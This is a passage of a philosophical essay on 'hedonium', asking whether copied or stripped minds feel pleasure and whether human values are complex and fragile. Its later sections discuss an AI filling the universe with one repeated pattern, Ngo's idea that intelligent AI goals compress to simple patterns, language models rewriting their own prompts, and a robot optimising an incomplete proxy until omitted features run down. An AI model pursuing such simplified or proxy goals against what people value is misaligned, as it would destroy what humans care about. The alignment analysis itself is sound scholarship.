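The more detail a program contains, the harder it is to relabel. A single stored number could represent happiness, suffering or a price, but a program that keeps track of soldiers, orders, deaths and retreats could hardly be about anything except a battle. Armstrong suggests three ways to check what a system's symbols mean. An observer can test whether the system makes good predictions, and even a rough one, such as that a battle will involve deaths, shows some understanding. An observer can also replace all the words with nonsense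 and see whether the relations between them still allow only one sensible interpretation. For more abstract ideas, an observer can check for features the idea should have. For example, nostalgia for childhood should arise when a person sees a house like the one she grew up in, and the evidence is better if no programmer deliberately added that link.

Under these checks, a program needs a lot of storage and computation to be happy. Suppose that the happy state includes remembering an earlier happy state, as the harbour hour included remembering an old joke. If someone changed the label "memory" to "spatula", an observer should still be able to work out that "spatula" means memory. The program would therefore have to store many memories, retrieve them and use them every time it ran. If it referred to a memory system stored elsewhere, someone could replace that system and change the label's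 meaning without changing the program.

Expecting happiness is similar. Events can confirm or disappoint an expectation, and a person can revise it. But if the program runs identically every time, its expectations will always be right or always be wrong, and Armstrong thinks they then stop being expectations. He raises the same problem about a mind that values being free to explore. In a universe packed with copies of that mind, there is nowhere to explore, so being able to explore means the same to it as being unable to.

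So he instead recommends a vast number of varied minds with real choices and real interactions, made as happy as possible. He would probably not object to these, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the right name for them, since they would be agents with many features, one of which is extreme happiness.

### Feeling happy in a false world

The argument about swapped words defeats the naive program, since the label was the only reason to think the program was happy. It is less effective against a stripped-down brain. Someone who keeps the reward circuitry from a real brain believes it feels pleasure because similar circuitry produces pleasure in people, not because of its label. She may be wrong about how much else the circuitry needs, but swapping words can't show that she is.

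One commenter raised the general objection that Armstrong had asked what it takes for a mind to mean something, which may be a different question from what it takes to feel something. The commenter mentioned the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that information in a brain becomes conscious when it is widely available to attention and the control of action, seems to be happening now, and forms part of an experienced world. An animal could meet these conditions and perhaps be as happy as a person.

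Armstrong replied that this would not be the happiness of an agent comparable to a human. Either hedonium has to be more complex than people expect, or happiness does not require a sophisticated agent. He thought the minimum complexity would be above that of a human mind, because hedonium had to include both the mind and an environment rich enough to ground it. His second alternative concedes a lot, because a hedonist who wants pleasure has no reason to insist on a human if a mouse can feel as much of it.

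Another commenter defended the Boltzmann Napoleon. To have exactly Napoleon's thoughts for a day, it would have to start in the same state as his brain and then, by coincidence, receive the same signals that his eyes and ears sent him. It would reason correctly from the evidence it had, just as mathematicians reason correctly about perfect circles, which do not exist. A third commenter replied that mathematicians choose their abstractions because they are useful for thinking about the real world. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the Boltzmann brain is insane, because someone can be completely wrong about where he is and still think clearly.

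Armstrong accepts that a mind that has only ever lived in a virtual world can have meaningful thoughts, as his virtual Napoleon does. A critic objected that an engineer could then move the virtual world into the same program as the mind. The combined program would have no contact with anything outside it, yet its symbols would supposedly still have meaning. If Armstrong accepts this, a builder with enough computation can ground the mind's symbols by including a virtual harbour in the sealed program.

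The most direct objection concerned wireheading, the stimulation of the brain's reward system with an electrode or a drug. A commenter suggested filling the universe with wireheaded humans, or just their brains. They would apparently feel a great deal of real pleasure while doing almost nothing worthwhile, so it would be strange if the same process in a computer required minds with lives worth living. Armstrong asked in what sense these people would still be human if they never had other experiences or used their memories. If we could lobotomise them without changing anything, he wrote, "are they not already lobotomised?"

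This is a good reason not to envy wireheads, but it gives us little reason to deny that they feel pleasure. A lobotomy might also change more than this suggests, because wireheads, like the blissful meditators, might depend on systems they never seem to use.

Pain makes the view harder to accept. Suppose a Boltzmann brain is in exactly the state of someone whose arm is being crushed. It has no arm, and its beliefs about the machine crushing it are false. Few of us would be comfortable concluding that it feels nothing. At least one philosopher has argued that such brains are unconscious, partly to avoid the puzzles they cause in cosmology. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* holds instead that what matters is whether a person could tell the difference "from the inside", without a mirror or an outsider's help. The essay acknowledges trouble with some of the implications,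 but its principle explains much better why the brain's state seems to matter even though it has no arm.

Armstrong also applied his argument to suffering. A powerful AI might predict how people would behave by simulating them in terrible situations, and the simulated people might really suffer. He thought this would not happen if the part of the AI that made the predictions only produced sentences about suffering, with words that anyone could safely redefine. While we are unsure how much grounding a feeling needs, a builder should not assume that a poorly grounded mind is happy, or that it cannot be in pain.

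### Swampman and the experience machine

For Armstrong, grounding depends mostly on how well a mind fits the world it is in now. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the mind's history matters too. In 1987 he imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree beside him into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English, goes to his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

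Davidson argued that Swampman does not recognise these friends, because he has never met them, and that Swampman does not mean "house" when he makes the sound, because he never learned the word from anyone. Davidson could not see how Swampman could have any thoughts. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* makes a similar point about a brain that forms by chance in the same state as the author's. The author has beliefs about Barack Obama, but nothing connects that brain to Obama, so its beliefs cannot be about him.

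If Davidson is right, a copy could match the woman on the harbour wall molecule for molecule and still not be relieved about her daughter. On a phenomenal account of pleasure, Swampman can presumably still enjoy the sun on his back, but on Feldman's account he has no pleasures, because he has no beliefs.

Davidson's argument favours copying over design. Swampman resembles Davidson by accident, but a deliberate copy of the woman would be the way it is because of her, and she is the way she is partly because of her daughter. A photograph shows a particular girl because light from that girl produced it, and a print of the photograph still shows her. A copied memory might likewise still be about the real daughter. An invented memory of a child who never existed would have no such connection. Davidson might not have been satisfied, since the copy would not have learned its words from anyone. But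 the copy has a better claim to be thinking about a real person than Swampman does, or than a mind whose designer made up all its memories.

Even if the copy's relief is about the daughter, its belief that she left hospital this morning will be false. Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason to care about this in 1974. He imagined a machine that can give you any experience you like. While you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you don't remember that you are in the tank. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them, and to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

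Hedonists often reply that people are simply attached to the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine they had always been in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half wanted to stay. So some of the reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to change. But about half wanted to leave an enjoyable life for an unknown one, and very few should have wanted that if people cared only about the quality of their experience.

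Suppose the woman learned that her happiest hour had taken place in Nozick's experience machine, and that her daughter was still in hospital. She probably wouldn't say the hour had been as good as she thought. The experience machine is therefore as much an objection to copied brains as to stripped ones, and it gives the builder a reason to copy more of the world.

Anyone who tries to copy the hour faithfully will find it hard to know where to stop. The relief is true only if the daughter has really recovered, which means she must really have been ill. The joke on the harbour wall depends on another joke from twenty years earlier. A copy with enough history to make the woman's beliefs about the hour true would include months of fear and pain, and might contain less pleasure overall than an ordinary life. A hedonist would reasonably refuse to build it. She could use false memories of the illness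 instead and say that the copy's hour was as good as the original, because she thinks only the feeling counts. Someone who agrees with Nozick would probably stop trying to reproduce the hour and help actual children recover.

### A trillion copies of one hour

A hedonist who is content with false memories can return to copying the brain, but she then has to ask whether running the same hour twice produces twice as much pleasure. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, uses "Duplication" for the view that two identical brains have two experiences and "Unification" for the view that they produce only one.

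Unification would defeat the purpose of faithful copying, because the more faithful a copy is, the less experience it would add. If the woman's happiest hour has already happened, a perfect copy of it adds none, because the universe already contains that experience.

Bostrom gives several reasons to reject Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no more pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. It seems absurd that torture could become harmless because somebody in another galaxy is already in exactly the same state. And if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, chance will have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so Unification would imply that nobody can create new pleasure or pain.

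He adds an argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our reading because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, seeing 3.1 is no rarer than seeing 2.7, and our measurement gives us no evidence about the true temperature.

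These arguments are strong, though the one about ethics in an infinite universe is the weakest. On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor named Bruno called it "wishful thinking", since an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. He thought that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Duplication does not fully solve the problem either. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy hours, adding another does not make the total larger, so a hedonist needs some other way to count what she has added.

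The builder could also easily avoid unification. It applies only to experiences that are exactly alike, so he could change a small detail each time, such as the colour of a boat. Forty details with two versions each would give him more than a trillion different hours. If noise made each emulation drift, he would not have to plan the changes. Whether variety makes the hours more valuable is a separate question.

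Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious. He imagines splitting every wire and component of the computer running it in half, and asks when one mind becomes two. It must happen when someone inserts a sheet of insulation between the halves, because each half can then respond independently if its inputs change. Imagining a dividing line isn't enough, and moving the insulated halves apart makes no further difference.

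In this example the strength of the current has no effect on the computation, so the two halves together need no more energy than the original. A designer of hedonium could therefore double the pleasure by inserting some plastic, and then split each half again. The wires would become unreliable once they were very thin. Bostrom considers computers whose parts give the right output only with a certain probability, and which complete the program by luck. He suggests that they might produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, which would feel exactly like a whole experience to whoever had it. If so, further splitting would eventually stop being worthwhile. Some readers will think that a sheet of plastic could not double the happiness in the universe, and will take this as evidence that running the right program is not enough for consciousness.

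The duration of an experience is in doubt, as well as the number of copies. A fast enough computer could run the woman's hour in a second. If the value of an experience depends on how long it seems to last, the hour keeps all its value, but if it depends on clock time, the hour loses almost all of it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this among the open questions about how to value pleasure and pain.

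Armstrong had two further worries about running one program everywhere. One was that having many copies might make it more reasonable to reinterpret a happy program as a suffering one. The instructions for reinterpreting a single program might be much longer than the program itself, which makes the reinterpretation far-fetched, but they would be tiny compared with a trillion copies. This does not look like a serious problem. A description of a trillion identical copies only has to add "repeat this a trillion times" to the description of one, so it is hardly longer and the reinterpretation is just as far-fetched as before.

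His other worry was that running a program in a trillion places might amount to running it once, recording the result and playing the recording everywhere else. On Bostrom's account, a builder has some grounds for treating these differently. Each neuron's activity in a running emulation depends on the others, so if someone altered one, the rest would respond. Altering one moment of a recording doesn't change the next. If consciousness requires parts that would respond in this way, playing the recording produces no pleasure, and the builder must run the whole mind every time.

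## Whether the details matter or are accidents

Even if the builder runs the whole mind every time, nothing new will ever happen in a universe filled with copies of one hour. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a future much like this as an example of one that had lost almost all its value. He imagined a powerful mind that shared nearly every human value but did not dislike repetition. It would find the best experience it could and replay it forever.

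Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single such detail can ruin the whole outcome. Others suspect that many of the details are accidents of evolution that we would happily give up if we thought about them clearly. If they are right, copying those details wastes energy, because nothing worth having would be lost without them.

### A telephone number with a wrong digit

Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis is that human values cannot be compressed into one or a few simple rules. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes them as having high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that stated them would be long. His separate fragility of value thesis is that losing even a small part of our values could produce a future that most of us would find unacceptable. The wiki compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's telephone number correctly,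 which does not connect you to somebody 90 per cent like your friend.

The main evidence for complexity is that people seem to value many different things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena listed health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, among others. People often try to shorten such lists by arguing that one item is only a means to another, such as that freedom matters only because free people are happier. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that a sufficiently powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom, since it could set brains directly to maximum happiness. Anyone who would miss the freedom must therefore value it for more than the happiness it brings.

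Arbital also argues from the fact that very few long strings of data have short descriptions. A random string of 1,000 bytes has less than one chance in a trillion trillion of being compressible to 990 bytes. But this applies to human values only if they resemble a random string. Tables of the planets' positions look irregular too, and Newton reduced them to a few laws. Arbital accepts that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit can also understand relativity. It holds that value has no such core. Frankena's list makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

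Values could also be complex without being fragile. A photograph takes up millions of bytes, yet you can still recognise the face after scrambling one pixel in twenty, whereas a single wrong digit makes a short telephone number useless. Arbital claims that values are more like the telephone number. In its example, an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI with 950 of them might create no value because the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious. Yudkowsky's examples include a universe of genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, and a mind that feels as if it has made a discovery or found the perfect lover but has done neither.

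These examples are not equally convincing. Nearly everyone would agree that a universe without consciousness is worthless, but a hedonist sees nothing wrong with false discoveries, and at least one of Yudkowsky's readers was unmoved by the repeated experience. Yudkowsky himself says only that there is more than one detail whose omission would be fatal. Another reader compared values to a tower, which will probably fall if it loses one of four beams but may stand if it loses one of twenty-five. So a designer needs to know how much value depends on each detail, which she cannot learn from a list of them.

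A faithful copy of the harbour hour would include all the digits, even those nobody knows. But it would not include novelty, because novelty is not a property of any single hour. A builder who copied the hour perfectly a trillion times would have made the future Yudkowsky warned about. To preserve novelty by copying, he would need a larger exemplar, such as a whole life or a whole town, and copying that would raise the same problem.

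### Complex values and simple futures

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, pointed out that complex values can be satisfied by a simple future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, which it cares about far more than everything else combined. While it has no means of doing this, the alien makes friends, enjoys music and seems much like anyone else. If it ever passes its values to a very powerful AI, the universe will become extremely simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

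Simple values can also lead to a complicated future. The four combinations are easiest to see with examples:

| | Simple future | Complex future |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple values** | A hedonist finds that one tiny design yields the most pleasure and repeats it everywhere | A hedonist finds that intense pleasure needs friends, surprises and long memories, and builds varied societies |
| **Complex values** | Dai's alien fills the universe with orgasmium | Someone who values everything on Frankena's list builds a civilisation that has all of it |

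One of Dai's readers objected that a simple rule can never require a complex result, because "whatever scores highest by this rule" is already a short description of the result. That is correct if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. The Mandelbrot set is simple in this sense because a one-line formula generates it, even though its shape is endlessly intricate. But someone who hopes for a rich future wants many different things to happen in it, and does not mind if a short program could have generated them all.

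Dai suspected that we might resemble the alien more than we realise. Most of our desires are easy to satisfy with a galaxy's resources, and the few that keep growing would then determine what the galaxy looked like. Suppose that nine of the woman's ten values are worth at most 100 units each, however much energy she devotes to them, while pleasure is worth one unit per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the nine are worth at most 900 units together, and pleasure is worth about 100 billion. If an AI did not know about the other nine, she would lose less than one part in 100 million of the total value.

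Dai acknowledged that the calculation depends on adding the values together. If they multiply instead, so that pleasure without love or truth is worth nothing, the same AI would leave her with nothing of value. This is Moore's question about organic wholes again, applied to a galaxy.

It is also unclear whether pleasure can keep growing when friendship cannot. One woman can keep up only so many friendships and feel only so much pleasure. A galaxy could hold more pleasure because it could hold more minds, and those minds could have more friendships too. In the example, she wants friendship for herself but pleasure for the universe. If she wants both for the universe, both keep growing, and the choice between them is as hard as before.

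Dai hesitated before publishing his argument. He thought people who underestimate the complexity of value are arguably in more danger than people who overlook his point, and that someone might use the argument as an excuse to cling to one great moral principle.

### What people would keep on reflection

In a later post, Dai questioned whether our values are complex. Our present likes and dislikes certainly are. But if a person's real values are those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree, she might discard most of that complexity in the process.

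He used boredom as an example. He could see that he felt bored and that boredom affected what he did, but not why he should turn it into a goal. Sometimes he wished he were harder to bore. His objection to a future in which people enjoyed the same thing for ever was that it looked too easy. When he asked why that was bad, he could find only a wish to show others that he liked a challenge, which did not seem a good enough reason.

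A reader asked Dai whether he would also discard sympathy for other conscious beings. Dai answered that if he thought about it for long enough, it became unclear why he would want to keep that either. This makes his method look less reliable, because anyone who keeps asking why something matters, even pleasure, will eventually run out of answers. Dai's questions may show only that boredom is one of the things we can't give further reasons for valuing.

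Reflection could also lead people in different directions. The same reader said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his. Dai agreed that two people might end up far apart just by thinking. He also said that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words, because people start with feelings and habits and need a reason to make any of them into a goal. An abstractor likewise needs a reason to value a detail. A copyist would say that Dai has put the burden of proof on the wrong side, and his argument doesn't show that she is wrong.

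Some human complexity is plainly accidental. Dai mentions the random swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, and how easily some people become addicted to gambling. Elsewhere he mentions the taste for salt and sugar, which he would replace with something more interesting without much hesitation. A copyist can accept these examples. She drops a detail when she has a good reason, and many people with these traits give her one because they would like to be rid of them. But she resists treating details that nobody has examined as accidental too.

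Another of Yudkowsky's readers took that step using the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. Its engineers could have worked out a replacement because they knew what the formula was for. If human values are likewise tools for some simpler purpose, anyone who knows the purpose can replace them. Somebody replied that if Deep Blue had loved computing the 8,000 parts of its formula, it would have had no reason to care that its programmers wanted to win at chess.

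The reply seems right about evolution. Natural selection gave us love and curiosity because they helped our ancestors reproduce, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should replace them with something that reproduces faster. Pleasure is a better candidate than reproduction for the simpler purpose behind love and curiosity, because people do care about pleasure. But a hedonist still has to show that people care about love only for the pleasure in it.

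Hedonism may also be less simple than it sounds. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant listed questions that even a utilitarian with a single value has to answer: how to count identical minds, whether storing a bigger number in a program can make its pleasure ten times as valuable, whether to maximise the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Each answer could change what the utilitarian should build. The participant added that utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years towards a theory precise enough to program. Dai replied that until recently hardly any of them had a motive to try. He may be right, and the finished theory might still be far shorter than a description of everything people value. But nobody has written it yet, so the hedonists' description is incomplete too.

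### Two piles of money

One enthusiast for hedonium attributes people's dislike of the idea to what the enthusiast calls value conflation. Suppose Jack wants as much money as possible and has to choose between a large pile of one-dollar bills and a smaller pile of hundreds. He stands too far away to read the numbers, so he picks the large pile, confusing its size with its value. If he had grown up where there were only one-dollar bills, he might find it hard even to understand his mistake. The enthusiast thinks that hedonium would give people what they ultimately want, but that they reject it because they are looking for the signs that usually accompany what they want.

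Being human is supposed to be only a sign of what matters. In a million years our descendants may have evolved into a new species, and most of us would still care whether they were happy. This example shows that belonging to our species is not what counts. But these descendants would presumably have friends, memories and plans, so the example does not show that we would care as much about a mind without these.

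Supporters of hedonium argue that variety doesn't matter in itself either. Many people prefer five seconds on a beach followed by five seconds at a waterfall to ten seconds on the beach, even when told that every second is equally pleasant. Supporters reply that these people are imagining a little excitement when the scene changes, which would make the waterfall more pleasant than the beach, contrary to the assumption. If they instead imagine losing their memory every second, so that nothing can feel new, the two options seem equally good. By the same reasoning, a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss would be better than an ordinary, fairly happy one.

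This warning about thought experiments is reasonable, because it is very hard to imagine a change of scene without imagining that it is refreshing. Our reactions to the beach and the waterfall are therefore weak evidence that variety matters in itself. They are equally weak evidence that it doesn't, because ten seconds is too short for anyone to mind repetition. Someone who dislikes the thought of a trillion identical hours may be objecting to something absent from ten seconds on a beach.

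The enthusiast also uses an unusual definition of valence, based on which moments of your life you would most like to live again. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that we prefer moments of high valence. But preferring each moment does not settle what we would want from a long series of them. Someone might choose her favourite song every time she was offered a single song, and still not want to hear it a million times and nothing else.

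To rule this out, the enthusiast gives a more general argument. If you prefer one scenario to another, your reason must correspond to a difference between them that we can "point at and describe". The enthusiast also assumes that a complete description of a scenario's experiences is a complete description of the scenario. So nothing outside the experiences can matter, and the value of the whole must be the sum of the valence of its moments.

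The premise that we must be able to describe the difference is too strong. Supervenience does require scenarios that differ in value to differ in some other way, but that difference can matter before anyone can describe it. When the Royal Navy switched from lemons to limes, a sailor who preferred lemons because they had always worked against scurvy could not have described the relevant difference. The enthusiast would have to say that he was confusing lemons with some unnamed property that usually went with them. In a sense he was, since the property was vitamin C, but his best policy was still to insist on lemons.

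People can also point to details they cannot describe. Raffman's trained listener can point to the higher of two notes that she has no names for, and if she prefers that note, she has not made a mistake. Anyone who demands a description before taking a preference seriously is assuming that unformulated details do not count.

The final step fails even if we grant the premises. Suppose A and B are different but equally pleasant hours. One universe contains A twice, and another contains A and B once each. Anyone who reads the complete lists of their experiences, "A, A" and "A, B", can see that the first has a repeat, so we can easily describe the difference in variety without any fact from outside the experiences. The enthusiast's premises allow us to value each list by adding up all the pleasure, but they also allow us to count each distinct hour only once.

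### How bliss would seem from inside

Another reason people who reject hedonium may be picturing it badly is that they imagine it from outside, as a warehouse of identical machines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, asks readers to consider how optimal pleasure would seem to whoever felt it. He thinks it would be nothing like the experience of a rat on a heroin drip, and describes it as "roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". He calls casual scorn for such pleasure foolish.

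This is a fair reply to anyone whose only complaint is that the machines look dull. It is less useful to a designer deciding what to build, because we know laughter, victory and love from rich human lives. Carlsmith says the best pleasure would go far beyond them. That may be true, but his description gives no reason to think that a mind too small to love anyone could feel something like love but better.

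He also rejects one of the most ambitious arguments for hedonism, which he calls meta-ethical hedonism. Its defenders say we know that pleasure is good in a way that we know nothing else is. When you look at a ripe tomato, you may be wrong about the tomato, but it seems you can't be wrong about how red it looks to you. They think we are aware of the goodness of pleasure just as directly, whereas our beliefs about the value of truth or freedom could easily be mistaken. A designer who accepted this would have a principled reason to build the pleasure and ignore the rest.

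Carlsmith tests the argument on Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a great discovery and loves her family. She has signed several statements refusing to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan decides that she would be happier in one, so he drugs her, puts her in it and leaves an unconscious android with her family. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and feels strongly that Allan has wronged her. Wendell also believes that the pleasure of a hot bath is good. According to the meta-ethical hedonist, he is directly aware that the pleasure is good but has only a doubtful intuition that Allan wronged Phoebe.

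Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that Wendell is directly aware of how the bath feels, but denies that Wendell can learn from this that the feeling is good. Some philosophers think that goodness is something over and above the natural world. If they are right, Wendell will find only the feeling, however closely he examines it. Carlsmith points out that if this extra goodness had belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, we would have exactly the same attitudes we have now. Other philosophers think that goodness just is some natural property. If so, Wendell has to find out which property the word "good" refers to, and he can't learn that one candidate is the right one just by being closely acquainted with it.

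None of this shows that hedonism is false, and Carlsmith says there are interesting arguments for it. But it does mean that a hedonist has to weigh her conviction about pleasure against other people's convictions about freedom and truth, without claiming that hers is of a different and safer kind. She may well be more certain that agony is bad than that knowledge is good, as most people are, but that is no reason to conclude that knowledge is worthless.

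### Copying the faults as well

A builder who copies every detail of the harbour hour that might matter will reproduce its flaws a trillion times. The woman may have had a stiff neck, for example, or spent two minutes worrying about the car park.

Someone who fills the universe with copies of the happiest human hour will also reproduce the limits of the human brain. Natural selection did not favor brains that stay ecstatic for long, since a perfectly content animal would stop looking for food. The happiest hour anyone has lived is only the best that evolved brains have happened to produce. Suppose it scores 10 on some scale, and a brain with a few changes could reach 30. A universe of perfect copies would then contain a third of the pleasure that the same number of changed minds could have. Looking for a better exemplar would help only a little, because the choice is limited to hours that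 someone has already lived.

Some faults are worse than a stiff neck, such as people's tendency to work hardest when they have an enemy to hate. Several of Yudkowsky's readers hoped that humanity would outgrow this. One of them asked whether they would also give up their special concern for family and friends, which looks like part of the same loyalty to one's own group. Another answered that they gladly would, because families are only a lottery of birth, and that romantic love could go too. People agree that a faithful copy would preserve some faults, but they may disagree about which traits are faults, and the woman on the harbour wall would probably be appalled to lose the ones this reader would give up.

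The builder can make a copy and then correct it. He could remove the stiff neck with little risk, since most of us have had good hours with and without one. Correcting the worry or the loyalty is riskier, because it relies on a judgement about which details are faults, and copying was meant to avoid such judgements.

### Pleasure as a sign of something else

One critic of hedonistic utilitarianism reverses the diagnosis of value conflation, arguing that hedonists are the ones who have confused a sign with what it stands for. At present, only living things feel pleasure, so the way to get more of it is to improve somebody's life. Utilitarians who write about the far future often talk about creating as many happy lives as possible, and picture simulated people who learn, make art and spend time together. But pleasure and happy lives go together only because nobody yet has the technology to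 separate them.

A designer who wanted only pleasure might do better to simulate a short loop than a long stretch of life. She could simulate a man about to propose to his girlfriend, let him hear her say yes, and reset him. That would take far less computation than simulating their whole relationship. Simulating people who know each other also takes more computation than simulating people who live alone. If 1,000 simulated people all know each other, each needs a mental picture of the other 999, which makes 999,000 pictures. A thousand separate Robinson Crusoes need only a few trees and rocks each. Even if the Crusoes were somewhat less happy, she could run so many more of them with the same computing power that they might contain more pleasure. The best design might be a butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold over and over.

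The critic thinks a hedonist can't answer the objection by hoping that pleasure will turn out to require something like a human life. Imagine an economist who says that only a country's output matters, and defends this by arguing that output always rises with people's welfare. If he would stop caring about output once it no longer rose with welfare, then he cared about welfare all along. Similarly, someone who would reject the butterflies if they contained the most pleasure does not believe that only pleasure matters, even if butterflies in fact feel nothing.

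This argument is logically sound and a useful test for anyone who calls herself a hedonist. It does not refute someone who would honestly choose the butterflies. The critic admits this but finds her view absurd. A utilitarian could also say that pleasure counts only as part of a life, but then she must explain what the life adds. If she says a life needs beliefs and plans, she may have to conclude that the pleasures of many animals do not count either.

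So each side accuses the other of Jack's mistake. Jack can find out that he was wrong by walking up to the money and reading the numbers, but there is no such way to check the value of a happy life or a pleasant moment. Both accusations are good reasons to be less sure of one's first reaction, but we can't use either to decide which reaction to give up.

### Goals that lose their detail

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has used the appeal of hedonium to explain how a very intelligent AI might come to want something very simple. He starts from the idea that more intelligent minds compress what they know, replacing many separate facts with a few general concepts. A mind's goals are made of its concepts, so he expects the goals to become simpler too. The simplest goals would be those that an agent can check separately in each tiny region of space. An agent could count small molecular patterns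 this way, but it could not measure freedom or justice in so small a region.

Ngo finds it striking that some philosophers also seem to have started with the usual mixture of human concerns, looked for a principle behind them, and ended up at least somewhat in favour of filling the universe with one small, repeated pattern. If he is right, hedonium appeals to them partly because they have compressed human values too far.

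Ngo's readers objected that compression is supposed to preserve what it compresses. A mind that simplified its goals until they no longer captured what it wanted would become worse at pursuing them, which would be an odd result of greater intelligence. Another reader doubted that simpler beliefs would bring simpler goals, since a mind could restate its old goal in its new concepts. Ngo replied that he sees no clean line between goals and beliefs, and that his own brain often tries hard to simplify both. A third reader said more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled organism does, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most of us cannot understand.

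Others questioned the example of the philosophers. One said the vast majority of them do not favour hedonium. Another suggested that those who say they do may still listen to complex music and raise families, and Ngo agreed that most of these people are not fully committed.

Even if Ngo has correctly described how people become hedonists, hedonism might still be true. Newton also compressed a great deal of detail into a few rules. But astronomers could check his rules against the planets. When Mercury did not move as the rules predicted, they accepted the observations, and Einstein eventually replaced Newton's theory with a better one. In ethics, the closest thing to an observation is a person's judgement about a particular case. A hedonist who dismisses every judgement against her theory as value conflation discards the only data that could correct it. She can reasonably dismiss some of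 them, as astronomers discard readings from a faulty telescope, provided she can say what was wrong with each one apart from its disagreement with her theory.

### What a moral mistake could cost

Such mistakes could lose a great deal of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how close humanity, if it survives, is likely to come to the best achievable future. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares reaching that future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and near. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island may be very small. A society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the value within its reach through one moral error its members never noticed.

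They illustrate this by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between zero and one. The factors might include how happy people are, how many of them there are, and whether they treat other kinds of mind well. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value in its range. Averaging them would make a typical future about half as good as the best one, but multiplying them gives an expected value of only about 3 per cent of the best, with half of all futures below 1 per cent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors, the future might on average be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ of the best. This does not require a large failure in any factor, since two hundred factors at 80 per cent each would be enough.

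The same essay objects that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, so the model can't represent a future full of suffering, which would be worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so two moral disasters would make a good future. The model also assumes that a failure in one respect spoils success in all the others, which Dai's argument denied. It shows how much could be at stake if values multiply, but it doesn't establish that they do.

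A hedonist can turn the argument against the copyist. If pleasure is all that matters and a stripped mind produces a thousand times as much of it as a copied one, then a galaxy of faithfully copied harbour hours achieves 0.1 per cent of what was possible. The copyist thinks a galaxy of stripped minds achieves almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and both views are fussy. So we can't use the size of the possible loss to decide whether to keep the details, but the stakes make it more important to find out before anyone does something irreversible.

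A future with a tiny fraction of the best possible future's value could still be wonderful. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth only 0.001 per cent of the best one may sound barren, even though our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher. A galaxy of harbour hours could be a terrible waste by the hedonist's standards and still contain more happiness than there has ever been on Earth, whereas a galaxy of stripped minds could contain no happiness if the opponents of stripping are right.

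## Giving values to an AI when the description is incomplete

Only an AI could fill a galaxy with either kind of mind, and somebody would first have to give it a goal. Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and therefore needs a function that scores each possible world by how much happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. If he defines it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", he still has to define enjoyment, potentialities and human nature. He must keep going until every term is a mathematical operation or an address in the computer's memory.

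A programmer today could tell a language model to pursue happiness without defining it, since the word appears millions of times in the model's training text. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts with happiness as the aim. The prompts began to discuss the models' own nature, and different models arrived at quite different theories of well-being, so a programmer who relied on the word alone would not know which goal he had set.

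More often, developers train an AI to earn a high score based on examples or people's ratings. *Position* (2026) calls for language models optimised for our well-being, so real developers may soon face the same task as Bostrom's imagined programmer. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, any score they devise will leave something out. The damage depends on what a powerful optimiser does to the things its score omits.

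### How omitted features run down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this with a simple model. A person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a proxy, a stated goal that mentions only some of them. They assume that

- the person always prefers more of any feature, if the others stay the same;
- resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them;
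- each feature has a lowest possible level;
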